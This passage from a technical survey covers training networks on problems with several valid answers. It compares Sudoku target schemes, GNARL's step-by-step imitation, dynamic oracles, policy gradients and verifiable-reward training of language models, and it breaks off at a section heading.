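Using the smallest solution (the one that forms the smallest number when read in order) as the target raised accuracy on ambiguous puzzles by about 21 points but lowered it by 25 on puzzles with one solution. A variant that first renamed the digits in order of appearance did worse on both tests, with 22.7% and 36.9%. Choosing targets consistently was therefore not enough to make them good, perhaps because the smallest solution is hard to identify.

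Training on the original puzzles gave the best results on both tests. That network solved 99.3% of ambiguous puzzles, though it had seen none in training. (The results on ambiguous puzzles come from one run.) This supports discarding ambiguous examples when enough others are available, because the clues then fully determine every target. Nandwani and colleagues got a much lower 66.4%, which shows that the benefit varies with the network and the puzzles.

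### Choosing the target from the current draft

MinLoss did much better in *Proximal Targets* (Daimi, 2026), which used the same type of network as the maze experiments. Half of the training Sudokus were ambiguous, with 2 to 64 solutions each, and an exact solver had listed every solution. The network starts with a random draft of the grid and revises it in eight passes, each with its own training target. The table shows the share of ambiguous test puzzles that one run solved, and the share of each puzzle's solutions that 20 runs from different random drafts found.

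| Target for each pass | Puzzles solved | Solutions found |
|---|---|---|
| One stored solution | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| The first solution a solver finds | 51.3% | 8.3% |
| Solution nearest the pass's output (MinLoss) | 98.3% | 14.7% |
| Solution nearest the pass's input | 98.8% | 53.6% |

A network four times larger did no better when trained on the stored solution, reaching 2.4%. Training on a new random solution in each pass gave only 3.2%, so seeing too few solutions was not the only reason the network did poorly with a single reference.

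The solver's first solution is a consistent target, but it is hard to learn to predict. If the network finds a different valid solution, this target would also train it to change at least four cells of a correct grid, because any two solutions to the same Sudoku differ in at least that many. This is like the second penalty in the flow example.

Daimi's own method trains on the proximal target, which is the valid solution that differs from the current draft in the fewest cells. The draft is part of the network's input, so the input determines the target. If the draft is already correct, it is the target. Daimi also proves that correcting some of the wrong cells doesn't change which solution is nearest, provided ties are broken in a fixed order. Successive passes therefore work toward the same solution.

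MinLoss, which chooses the target based on the learner's output, was almost as accurate, so the extra components are useful mainly to someone who wants different solutions from different starting points.

The completeness of the list probably matters more. Daimi argues that if the data list only some solutions, the nearest listed one depends on which solutions were included, and the network doesn't have that information. Part of the original ambiguity then returns. The maze experiments used samples of 8 or 64 paths, so training may have penalised valid paths that were missing from the sample. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the larger sample covered more paths and gave a lower score.

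### When the nearest answer is cheap to compute

Some valid sets have enough structure that a program can find the nearest answer without listing all the others. A common case is an unordered output, such as the objects in a photograph. A network with two output slots can correctly list a cat and a dog in either order, but an ordinary loss would penalise the order that isn't recorded in the data.

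A *matching loss* first pairs the predictions with the recorded objects in the way that gives the lowest total loss:

matching loss = the minimum over all orderings σ of Σ ℓ(prediction *i*, object σ(*i*))

Suppose the first slot gives dog a probability of 0.6 and cat 0.4, and the second gives dog 0.3 and cat 0.7. The loss is −ln 0.4 − ln 0.3 = 2.12 if the target order is cat then dog, and −ln 0.6 − ln 0.7 = 0.87 if it is dog then cat. The training program uses dog then cat because its loss is lower.

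Ten objects have 3,628,800 orderings, but the best pairing can be found without trying them all. Finding it is the assignment problem that Yavlovich and colleagues studied with workers and jobs. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly in a number of steps proportional to *n*³, on the order of a thousand for ten objects. The result is the same as MinLoss over a complete list, but only one order needs to be recorded in the data, because every other valid answer is a rearrangement of it.

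A similar shortcut works for shortest paths. Every step along a shortest path ends one cell closer to the goal, so a program can work backwards from the goal and store, for each cell, the lowest-loss shortest path from there. The path stored for the start cell has the lowest loss of all the shortest paths, however many there are. Repeating the maze experiment with this path as the target would show whether using samples of 8 and 64 paths limited MinLoss's results.

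### What it costs to obtain the valid set

For most puzzles, listing every solution requires a solver that can already do what the network is supposed to learn. Nandwani and colleagues built their ambiguous Sudokus from 17-clue puzzles with one solution. They removed a clue, which always creates more solutions because no 16-clue Sudoku has only one, then added some digits back while keeping the puzzle ambiguous. They used a solver to find all the solutions and dropped puzzles with more than 50. A 16-clue puzzle can have as many as 10,000 solutions, so complete lists quickly become impractical.

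Daimi runs a search from the current draft instead of using a list of solutions. The solver fills the most constrained cell first and tries the draft's digit before any other, so it tends to reach a solution that resembles the draft. Each search took about 55 to 75 steps. A learner trained on the solution found this way, called the proximal target, solved 93.8% of Sudokus with more than 10,000 solutions, compared with 0.0% for one trained on a single stored solution. On Nandwani and colleagues' benchmark, where the training data list at most five solutions per puzzle, the proximal target reached 89.3% and a single stored solution 6.3%.

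If only a validity check is available, the network can generate its own list of valid answers. For the last row of the maze table, Shi and colleagues ran three rounds in which they collected eight predictions per maze, kept the valid ones as new targets, and trained the network further. A similar procedure on ambiguous Sudokus lowered accuracy on the single-solution test from 62.2% to 56.9%. These rounds can only teach the network answers it can already produce, so they don't replace a list that covers the whole valid set.

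A network can also learn the rules of the puzzle instead of its solutions. *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2023) trains a network to predict which combinations of values the puzzle forbids, and an exact solver then fills the grid. Training never compares the solver's solution with the reference, so it doesn't penalize a different valid solution. On Nandwani and colleagues' benchmark, the method trained on one of the listed solutions at a time, chosen at random, and solved 100% of the test puzzles after about 12 minutes of training. Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues report the same accuracy with a later version in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025).

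Their training loss builds on a measure that predicts each cell from the other cells of the same recorded solution. Because two Sudoku solutions differ in at least four cells, the other 80 cells leave only one valid digit, so there is hardly any ambiguity to penalise. The exact solver then chooses digits that fit together, which the factorised networks had to do themselves.

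## Can a learner be taught every valid next step?

A network can learn many solutions if it builds its answer one choice at a time and the training target at each step includes every choice that is still correct. Schutz and colleagues trained a network this way, and it produced a correct depth-first search on every 64-node test graph. Kujawa and colleagues had earlier tried to teach all the solutions together by averaging them into a single table of probabilities. This method worked fairly well for shortest paths but almost never for depth-first search on large graphs.

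Both methods avoid listing all the solutions, which can take a lot of computation. They need only the algorithm itself, changed so that it no longer breaks ties the same way every time.

### Averaging 20 runs into one target

Kujawa and colleagues use the parent frequencies from 20 runs with random tie-breaking as the training target. They also tried 50 and 100 runs but judged the gain too small to justify the extra computation. For the three-node graph, with every search starting at node 0, the target is roughly this:

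| | Parent is 0 | Parent is 1 | Parent is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Node 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Node 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this table and the network's prediction. To get a tree from the prediction, someone still has to pick a parent for each node. If a program draws each parent separately, four results are equally likely:

| Parents drawn | Probability | Result |
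|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1] | 25% | Valid |
| [0, 2, 0] | 25% | Valid |
| [0, 0, 0] | 25% | Invalid, since the search would have gone from 1 to 2 before backing up |
| [0, 2, 1] | 25% | Invalid, since 1 and 2 are each other's parent |

A network that reproduced the table exactly would therefore be wrong half the time. The table contains the probability that node 0 is node 1's parent, but not that, if so, node 1 must be node 2's parent. This is the usual problem with a factorised output, and here it is already in the training target.

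Kujawa and colleagues tried to restore the missing dependence when drawing the parents. Their Upwards procedure starts with the node least likely to be anyone's parent. It draws that node's parent, then the parent's parent, and so on until it reaches a node that already has a parent. Once a node has a parent, it can't become the parent of a node drawn later, which prevents loops but can also rule out the correct answer. Suppose the procedure starts at node 1 and draws node 0 as its parent. The correct answer now requires node 2 to be a child of node 1, but the restriction forbids it. The AltUpwards variant drops the restriction, which makes the draws independent again, and it usually did better.

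For shortest paths, the Beam procedure samples possible parents, traces paths back towards the source and keeps the three shortest at each stage. The table shows the share of valid draws out of five per graph, averaged over five training runs. The training graphs had 4 to 16 nodes.

| Task and graph size | Drawn from the algorithm's own probabilities | Drawn from the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|
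| Bellman-Ford, 5 nodes | 100% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford, 16 nodes | 100% | 90% |
| Bellman-Ford, 64 nodes | 100% | 54% |
| Depth-first search, 5 nodes | 80% | 77% |
| Depth-first search, 16 nodes | 18% | 14% |
| Depth-first search, 64 nodes | 5% | 3% |

The depth-first rows use AltUpwards. Even with the algorithm's own probabilities, only 5% of the trees it drew were valid at 64 nodes, so a perfectly trained network would gain only about 2 points. Most of the failure comes from the encoding and the method of sampling from it. A separate accuracy table in the paper lists 0% for AltUpwards at both 16 and 64 nodes.

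Training on one reference solution worked better on moderately sized graphs. Kujawa and colleagues' standard network, trained on the benchmark's single trace, produced a valid depth-first tree for 48% of 16-node graphs, but for none of the 64-node graphs. Adding more correct solutions to the target seems to have made the results worse, because the network had no way to keep them separate.

### Why the averaging works for shortest paths

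In the shortest-path problem, any mixture of correct parents is itself correct. Let *d*(*v*) be the shortest distance from the source to node *v*, and *w*(*u*, *v*) the weight of the edge from *u* to *v*. Node *u* can be the parent of *v* in a correct answer exactly when

*d*(*v*) = *d*(*u*) + *w*(*u*, *v*)

This condition doesn't depend on any other node's parent. If every node's parent satisfies it, the weights along the path from *v* back to the source add up to *d*(*v*), so the path is a shortest one. The path can't loop because all the weights are positive. Drawing the parents separately therefore still gives shortest paths, provided that each parent is correct. Taking the most probable parent from the algorithm's own table also gave 100% at every size.

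Kujawa and colleagues suggest that the contrast also arises because a graph usually has many more depth-first trees than shortest-path trees, so the average blurs more solutions together. Breadth-first search could separate the two explanations. It often has many valid trees, but each node can take any neighbour one step closer to the start as its parent, whatever the other nodes do. Averaging should fail there too if the problem is the number of solutions, but work if the problem is the dependence between parents.

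For Bellman-Ford, the errors at 64 nodes come from the network's predictions and varied across training runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard network's 21% at that size isn't directly comparable, because it had to find the unique shortest paths in graphs with continuous weights. On 64-node graphs, nearly every draw from the multi-solution network gave a different tree, and 25 draws found about as many distinct valid trees as 25 runs of the randomised algorithm.

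### Can relabelling the nodes reveal other solutions?

A simpler approach keeps the ordinary network and gives it the same graph several times with the nodes renumbered. If the network breaks ties by number, new numbers might lead it to a different solution. Kujawa and colleagues tested this with five renumberings per graph. After they translated the answers back to the original numbering, the five answers for each graph were the same tree, for both algorithms and at every size.

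This result was expected, because the relabelling moved all of a node's inputs together, including the position number that the benchmark uses to break ties. A graph neural network distinguishes nodes only by their inputs and connections, so it should return the same tree under new labels. Bellman-Ford probably had no second solution to find, since the networks appear to have used the benchmark's usual continuous weights.

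Shuffling only the position numbers is a better test. Kujawa and colleagues trained new networks for it, using reference traces that broke ties by the shuffled numbers. The Bellman-Ford network still never found a second valid solution. The depth-first network produced valid solutions on only 6% of four-node graphs and on none of the larger ones, while the ordinary network did so on 100% of four-node graphs. Kujawa and colleagues suspect that ties were too rare for the network to learn the new rule. That explanation is odd for depth-first search, where ties are common. Another possibility is that the searches still started at the first node in the original numbering, which the shuffled inputs no longer identified.

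### Choosing one step at a time

Schutz and colleagues avoid the encoding problem by never requiring the learner to produce the whole tree at once. Their framework, GNARL (Graph Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning), treats an algorithm as a Markov decision process. This standard model of sequential choice consists of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule for how an action changes the state. The state must contain everything relevant to the next choice. A policy gives each available action a probability.

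For depth-first search, one round of the process works like this:

1. The network chooses a node to continue from.
2. The network chooses one of that node's neighbours to visit.
3. Ordinary code marks the neighbour as visited and records its parent.
4. The network receives the updated state and chooses again.

The training targets come from an expert program that computes all the correct choices in the current state. In step 1, the expert picks the deepest visited node that still has an unvisited neighbour. In step 2, it gives each of that node's unvisited neighbours the same probability. The network trains to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from these probabilities, the same type of loss Kujawa and colleagues used. It doesn't receive the benchmark's position numbers, because it has no tie-breaking rule to learn.

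In the three-node graph, a search that starts at node 0 has a target of 0.5 for node 1 and 0.5 for node 2. If the network picks node 1, the state then marks node 1 as visited and node 2 as unvisited. Node 1 is now the deepest node with an unvisited neighbour, so the next target gives probability 1 to continuing from node 1, and then probability 1 to visiting node 2. The result is [0, 0, 1]. If the network picks node 2 first, the result is [0, 2, 0] by the same reasoning.

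To produce the invalid tree [0, 0, 0], the network would have to continue from node 0 after visiting node 1, and that step has a target probability of 0. A network that matches its targets therefore produces each valid tree half the time and never produces an invalid one. The network has to learn to continue from node 1 because the code doesn't enforce it. The code blocks moves along edges that don't exist, but the edge from 0 to 2 exists.

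Choosing evenly among the valid next steps doesn't always make every solution equally likely. On a two-by-two grid of city blocks, a walker might choose north or east with equal probability whenever both lead to the destination. That walker takes "north, north, east, east" with probability 1/4, but "north, east, north, east" with probability 1/8. The difference matters only to someone who needs a fair sample of all the routes.

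The expert could also supply one randomly chosen correct step instead of the full set of probabilities. Schutz and colleagues note that this is easier to program but takes more training searches, because the network must learn the probabilities from single examples.

### Results on graphs of 64 nodes

The 2026 revision of the GNARL paper compares the method with several earlier networks, including Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete network. Two of the others had no public code: Hint-ReLIC, by Bevilacqua and colleagues, and G-ForgetNet, which limits how much hidden information it carries from one step to the next. Schutz and colleagues estimated the graph accuracy of these two by raising their published node accuracy to the 64th power. For depth-first and breadth-first search, these estimates are only lower bounds on correctness.

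| Task | Standard network | Hint-ReLIC (estimate) | G-ForgetNet (estimate) | Kujawa and colleagues | Discrete network | GNARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 52.6% | 97.5% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 24.2% | 100% | 15.4% | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Bellman-Ford | 12.4% | 5.4% | 59.0% | 54% | – | 93.6% |
| Prim | 2.6% | 0.0% | 4.3% | – | 100% | 59.0% |

Schutz and colleagues could check this kind of estimate for the standard network, where it was within 3 points of the measured graph accuracy on every task.

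GNARL's depth-first result is the strongest evidence that a network can learn all the valid next steps. But flexible supervision isn't the only way to reach that score. The discrete network matched it by imitating one fixed trace, and so did Hint-ReLIC with the help of reverse pointers. GNARL also differs from the standard network in several ways. Its code updates the state without error, and the network only chooses where to apply each update. A version of GNARL trained on a single search order, with position numbers in the input, would show how much the flexible targets contribute, but Schutz and colleagues don't report one.

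The Bellman-Ford and Prim results need a different explanation, because random weights leave only one correct final answer, and only the order of the steps is flexible. GNARL also had an advantage on these two tasks, since each run stopped as soon as its current tree was correct, which requires comparing the tree with a known solution. Schutz and colleagues gave the standard network the same stopping rule and twice as many steps, but its scores rose only to 14.8% and 3.6%. That comparison still somewhat favors GNARL, which takes about 475 steps on a Bellman-Ford problem while the standard network takes about 6, so GNARL has many more chances to pass through a correct tree.

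Taking small steps is also slow. Training took about a minute for depth-first search but 197 hours for Prim, and solving one 64-node Prim problem took 110 seconds on average on a single processor core. Failed runs account for much of that time, because they continue until they reach the limit of 8,192 steps.

GNARL can produce many solutions to the same problem. Schutz and colleagues ran the trained networks 100 times on one 64-node graph, drawing each step at random after raising the probabilities to the 20th power and rescaling them. This almost eliminates unlikely steps but keeps equally likely steps equally likely. All 100 breadth-first trees were correct and different from each other. For depth-first search, 96.9% of the trees were correct, and these also all differed. With a lower power, more of the draws were wrong.

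### Imitating an expert or following a reward

The same framework can train a network without an expert. Schutz and colleagues define a score *J* for each state, such as minus the length of a tour, and reward each step by how much it changes the score:

reward = *J*(new state) − *J*(old state)

Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so all routes to equally good results earn the same total. The network learns by trial and error, using proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning method.

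On the textbook algorithms, this worked much less well than imitation. For breadth-first search, a reward based on the share of nodes at the right distance led to perfect scores, but the training settings had to be chosen more carefully. When the only reward was for a fully correct final tree, one of five runs reached 100% and the other four stayed at 0%. For Bellman-Ford, no run scored above 40% on the validation graphs with any reward tried. Schutz and colleagues recommend imitation wherever an expert is available.

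The harder tests include the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. GNARL adds one unvisited city at a time, so every tour it produces is valid, though not necessarily short. The networks were trained on problems with up to 20 cities. The table shows how much longer than optimal their tours were, alongside results for the Christofides heuristic, a hand-designed method, and an earlier network that needed an extensive search to extract its tours.

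| Cities | GNARL, imitation | GNARL, reward | Earlier network | Christofides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 8.6% | 23.8% | 12.1% |
| 200 | 6.4% | 16.7% | 33.6% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 11.8% | 45.2% | 38.5% | 12.2% |

Imitation performed best at every size, and its advantage grew with the number of cities. The demonstrations were close to fixed-trace supervision, since each followed one optimal tour in one direction. The same tour in reverse is just as short, so at least two first steps are correct. But once the network has chosen a direction, the partial tour shows that direction, so little ambiguity remains.

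For minimum vertex cover, the order was reversed, and rewards worked slightly better than imitation at every graph size. The task is to select nodes with the lowest total weight so that every edge has at least one end in the selection. Schutz and colleagues measured the weight relative to a standard approximation algorithm. The ratio was 0.940 with imitation and 0.939 with rewards on graphs of 16 nodes, and 0.950 and 0.945 on graphs of 1,024 nodes.

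Here the expert gave equal probability to every remaining node in one optimal cover. The learner could therefore select those nodes in any order, but any node outside that cover counted as wrong, even if including it would have made the solution only slightly worse. A reward reflects how much worse a choice makes the solution, which may explain the reward's small advantage.

Imitation also depends on how good the expert is. No strong algorithm is known for another task, in which the learner adds edges to a graph to make it harder to disconnect. Schutz and colleagues tried imitating a greedy program that always adds the edge with the largest immediate benefit. In one type of 100-node graph, imitation raised the share of nodes that must be removed to split the graph by only 0.02 when the removals were targeted, while reward training raised it by 0.56. But when nodes failed at random, imitation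 did slightly better than reward training (0.60 against 0.52).

### What happens after a wrong step?

All the training states in GNARL's imitation experiments come from the expert's own runs. The expert chooses at random among correct steps, so it visits many different states, but it never makes a mistake. If the network makes one, it can reach a state unlike any it trained on. Schutz and colleagues report that such runs often fail, and that longer tasks suffer more because they offer more chances to make a mistake.

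A depth-first search of 64 nodes takes about 126 choices. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each choice, and after its first mistake every later choice is wrong as well. The expected number of wrong choices is then

Σ [1 − 0.999^*t*] ≈ 7.7, with *t* running from 1 to 126

If the network instead recovered immediately from each mistake, it would make only 126 × 0.001 ≈ 0.13 wrong choices on average. For small error rates, this number grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the number without recovery grows with the square of the number of steps. Real networks fall between these extremes.

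To learn to recover, a network needs targets for the states it reaches by mistake. Researchers who build parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, developed a systematic way to provide them. A dependency parser links each word to the word it depends on. In "She gave him the book", "She", "him" and "book" depend on "gave", and "the" depends on "book". A transition-based parser builds these links through a sequence of small moves, and a procedure called an oracle provides the correct moves for training. Traditional oracles give one sequence per sentence, even if several sequences produce the same links.

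In *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, Goldberg and Nivre (2012) introduced an oracle that gives a set of optimal moves for every state the parser can reach. If the correct structure is no longer possible, the optimal moves are those that lead to the best structure still reachable.

The arc-eager system in the title keeps some of the words on a stack and reads the rest from left to right. It has four moves:

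- Shift puts the next word on the stack.
- Left-arc makes the next word the head of the top word on the stack, meaning the word it depends on, and removes the top word.
- Right-arc makes the top word the head of the next word, then puts the next word on the stack.
- Reduce removes the top word, if it already has a head.

Suppose the parser has linked "She" to "gave" and has only "gave" on the stack. The next word is "him", and the correct move is right-arc. If the parser shifts by mistake, "him" goes on the stack without a head, and the parser can no longer link it to "gave". The parser can still get every other link right, whether it next shifts "the" or uses left-arc to make "him" depend on "the". A dynamic oracle would accept both moves. It would reject right-arc, which makes "the" depend on "him" and so loses a second link.

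A fixed sequence gives the wrong next move here. In one correct sequence, the move after linking "him" is reduce, but the parser can't reduce "him" because "him" has no head. The second penalty in the flow example is similar, because the network had already filled one path but still had that path as its target. A dynamic oracle for flow would compute the remaining augmenting paths from the network's own flow and accept any of them.

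The best reachable structure is harder to compute in some parsing systems than in others. Goldberg, Sartorio and Satta (2014), in *A tabular method for dynamic oracles in transition-based parsing*, showed how to compute it for two more parsers, including one for the widely used arc-standard system, which earlier work had left unsolved. Training with the new oracles improved accuracy on many languages.

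DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, applies the same idea to imitation learning in general. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011. It works in rounds:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train again, and repeat from step 2.

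DAgger determines which states get labels, and a dynamic oracle determines the labels themselves. If the expert in step 3 returns only one of several equally good actions, training still penalizes the learner for choosing any of the others. Combining the two methods removes both penalties from the flow example.

GNARL already has most of what this requires. Its experts for the textbook algorithms are programs that compute the correct choices from the current state, so they could label states that the network reaches by itself. In Bellman-Ford, for instance, a bad step can replace a node's distance with a larger one. The expert would then count any edge that lowers the distance again as a correct choice, and the network could learn to repair the error. For future work, Schutz and colleagues instead suggest a more elaborate method that would use a learned model of the environment to bring the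 network's runs closer to the expert's.

A mistake in a depth-first search can't always be repaired. Suppose the network has attached nodes 1 and 2 to node 0 even though an edge connects nodes 1 and 2. GNARL can change the parent of a visited node, so it could still move node 2 under node 1. But a run has only enough steps to attach every node of a connected graph once, so none is left for the repair. The oracle's designer then has to decide what counts as the best remaining result. In parsing, the number of correct links is a natural measure, but a partly correct depth-first tree may be useless.

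Computing the labels can also take a lot of work. For a maximum flow, one graph search finds an augmenting path or shows that none is left. For a partial tour, finding the best next city means solving another travelling salesperson problem, which is manageable with 20 cities but may not be with 1,000. Daimi's proximal targets for Sudoku also need a solver, which has to find a solution near the network's current draft every time the draft changes. For theorem proving, no procedure can decide in general whether a partial proof can still be completed, so no procedure can always identify every valid next step.

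## What is gained and lost by rewarding only the outcome?

Checking a finished answer is often much easier than working out every valid next step, so outcome-based supervision can work where a step-by-step expert is impractical. However, training without hints still compares the final output with one reference, whereas a reward based on a validity check accepts any correct answer.

### Training without hints

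In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that hints can limit a network. Hints often describe a sequence of small steps, while a graph network can update all its nodes at once. A network that learned insertion sort without hints reached almost all of its final answers in the first few steps. One trained with hints worked more sequentially, but its intermediate predictions had little connection to its final output.

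They made three changes to the usual network without hints:

1. A hint-trained network turns its hidden numbers into predicted hints at each step and takes them in again at the next. Networks without hints normally lack this loop. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept it but set no targets for it, so the network can pass on whatever information is useful.
2. They removed the position numbers from the input, except in three tasks, including depth-first search.
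3. They set the number of steps from the input size alone. Earlier networks without hints still took it from the reference algorithm's run.

For some tasks they also added a self-supervised objective, which needs no recorded answers. Any sorting method that only compares items treats [3, 1, 2] and [9, 0, 5] the same way, because their items are in the same relative order. A contrastive loss, similar to the one in Hint-ReLIC, makes the network's hidden representations of matching items alike at every step. Unlike Hint-ReLIC, this loss doesn't need the recorded trace to determine what should match, so it isn't tied to a particular sorting algorithm.

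The table shows the scores on inputs of 64 nodes, in per cent. The last column leaves out the contrastive loss.

| Task | Standard, no hints | Standard, hints | Hint-ReLIC | New network, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation points (nodes whose removal splits the graph) | 82 | 89 | 98 | 95 |
| Bridges (edges whose removal splits the graph) | 96 | 94 | 99 | 99 |
| Depth-first search | 34 | 40 | – | 35 |
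| Strongly connected components | 58 | 39 | 77 | 66 |
| Topological sort | 84 | 87 | 97 | 95 |
| Bellman-Ford | 93 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Breadth-first search | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Shortest paths in graphs without cycles | 98 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Dijkstra | 95 | 93 | 98 | 97 |
| Floyd-Warshall (shortest paths between all pairs) | 41 | 47 | 72 | 42 |
| Kruskal (cheapest connecting tree) | 92 | 91 | 96 | 93 |
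| Prim | 85 | 88 | 88 | 86 |
| Four sorting algorithms | 69–81 | 32–80 | 93–95 | 91 |
| Binary search | 93 | 75 | 90 | 85 |
| Minimum of a list | 99 | 98 | 99 | 100 |

The new network beat standard hint training on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of those wins amount to one, because the four sorting algorithms become the same task without hints. Hint-ReLIC was still better on most tasks, but the contrastive loss raised the sorting score to 98.7%, above every hint-trained result. The loss made almost no difference for finding a minimum spanning tree.

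Depth-first search had the lowest score. Bevilacqua and colleagues had reached 100% on it by adding reverse pointers to the hints. Removing the hints also took away those pointers but kept the arbitrary tie-breaking rule. The breadth-first result is puzzling because that algorithm's reference tree also depends on the position numbers, which this network didn't receive.

### Rewarding every valid path

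To reward validity instead, let *R*(*y*) be 1 if answer *y* passes the check and 0 if it fails. Training then maximises the expected reward, which is the network's chance of giving a valid answer:

*J* = Σ *p*(*y*) *R*(*y*)

The sum covers every possible answer, which is usually far too many to compute. The *policy gradient* gets around this:

gradient of *J* = Σ *p*(*y*) *R*(*y*) ∇ ln *p*(*y*)

Here ∇ is the slope with respect to the network's weights. Because each term is multiplied by *p*(*y*), a program can estimate the sum without a reference answer by drawing answers from the network, checking them and averaging *R*(*y*) ∇ ln *p*(*y*).

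With softmax probabilities, the push on the score of option *k* is

*pₖ* × (*Rₖ* − *J*)

Suppose that at the walker's first corner the network assigns probabilities of 0.5 to north, 0.3 to east and 0.2 to south. North and east are valid, so *J* is 0.8.

| Direction | Probability | Push with north as the reference | Push with a reward for validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (valid) | 0.5 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
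| East (valid) | 0.3 | −0.30 | +0.06 |
| South (invalid) | 0.2 | −0.20 | −0.16 |

The reference loss pushes east down harder than south because the network currently assigns east a higher probability. The reward pushes both valid directions up because each receives a reward above the average of 0.8.

Rewarding only the outcome removes the need for a list of valid answers, which CC-Loss requires, because the policy gradient only needs a way to check whether an answer is valid. However, its average gradient is that of CC-Loss multiplied by *Q*, the total probability of the valid answers. If the network is right once in a thousand attempts, the average gradient is a thousand times smaller than with CC-Loss.

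### Programs that meet a specification

*Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2018) compared the two kinds of training on the same task. The network writes programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving an agent around a grid and placing markers. It receives five pairs of grids, each showing a grid before and after the program runs, and has to write a program that produces all five changes. Many programs can do this. For example, a loop that runs four times may produce the same grid as a loop that runs until the agent reaches a marker.

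The researchers first trained the network on one reference program per task, then continued training with a reward of 1 for any program that was correct on the five pairs and a sixth, hidden pair. Because the network tended to sample the same programs repeatedly, they also tried computing the expected reward over the most probable programs from a beam search. The table gives percentages of test tasks.

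| Training | Correct, 1 million examples | Identical to reference | Correct, 10,000 examples | Identical to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference programs only | 71.9 | 39.9 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| Reward, random draws | 68.4 | 34.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward, beam search | 75.7 | 8.2 | 25.3 | 17.6 |
| Reward for the best of several, beam search | 76.2 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 16.3 |

With the large data set, the network produced correct programs more often after training with the beam-search reward, even though the share that exactly matched the reference fell from 39.9% to 8.2%. Scoring only exact matches would have made the network seem much worse after training. With the small data set, the reward doubled the share of correct programs.

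The sampling method mattered as much as the reward, though. Random sampling did worse than reference training on both data sets. Bunel and colleagues also couldn't get good results from reward training unless they started from the reference programs.

The beam-search reward also made the network's programs less varied. When the network could submit 50 programs per task, it solved 86.4% of tasks after reference training but only 83.5% after training with the beam-search reward. Its top programs had become versions of one program with useless additions, such as a left turn followed by a right turn. Rewarding the best of several programs raised the figure to 85.9%.

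### From Karel to language models

Developers now train language models in a similar way on mathematics and code, under the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In a common version, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward *rᵢ* of 1 or 0. Training then uses the advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average:

*Aᵢ* = *rᵢ* − average of *r*

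If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The check has to accept every correct answer, or it will favor particular solutions, just as a single reference does. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) describes tests that look for a specific software library, or fit the test author's own solution so closely that any other correct approach fails. Designers can find such faults by running the check on correct alternatives. *EngiWorld* (2026), a set of engineering tasks for AI agents, reports that all 85 alternatives it tested passed, although 80 came from one family of tasks.

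### When no attempt succeeds

If every answer in a group is wrong, the average reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a group of 32 attempts contains a correct answer only about 3% of the time. A reference solution would provide a target even when every attempt fails.

This affects a large share of real training problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, 32 attempts at each problem in a widely used mathematics collection. The model solved fewer than half of them even once. The same difficulty probably explains why only one of GNARL's five breadth-first runs succeeded when the reward was for a fully correct tree.

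Qu and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, but they didn't help. With a bonus for more random word choices, the model's output became increasingly random, and it solved no more of the hard problems. They also added easier problems, hoping the skills would transfer, but the model improved on those and stalled on the hard ones.

Showing the model the beginning of a written solution and asking it to continue did help. The model then reached the correct answer often enough to earn rewards, and some of what it learned carried over to the same problems without the opening. This raised the number of hard training problems it solved within 16 attempts by 10%. Its single-attempt accuracy on competition problems rose from 48% before training to as much as 58%.

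The reference solution guides the search here, but the model isn't penalised for departing from it as long as the final answer is right. The model still starts by following the reference solution, so this method may favour that solution's approach over others.

### Right answers from wrong steps

A single reward for a long answer gives little information about which steps helped. It reinforces every step of a successful attempt equally, including detours and mistakes that happened to cancel out. Useful steps should appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but it takes many samples to distinguish them.

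Mistakes that regularly lead to the right answer are worse, because more samples reinforce them. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), human graders examined solutions that models trained on outcomes wrote for 146 olympiad-style problems. The final answer was right in 117 cases, but the reasoning was sound in only 49.6% of those. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found flawed reasoning behind many correct answers to the hardest training problems, and the reasoning didn't improve as training went on.

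The effect of rewarding only the final answer varies with the task. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model this way on two problems, and its final answers improved on both. In activity scheduling, the model also got better at naming the activities that make up the solution. In the other problem, finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, it soon stopped writing out its reasoning and became worse than the original model at naming the sequence.

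Rewarding only the outcome can reward faulty reasoning, and the risk depends on how much of the work the check covers. If the check covers only a final number, an answer that is right by luck will pass. The checker for a formal language such as Lean examines every step of a proof, so a proof with an invalid step can't pass. The risk is greatest for proofs and explanations in ordinary language, because no program can check their steps with certainty.

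### Do step graders accept unusual steps?

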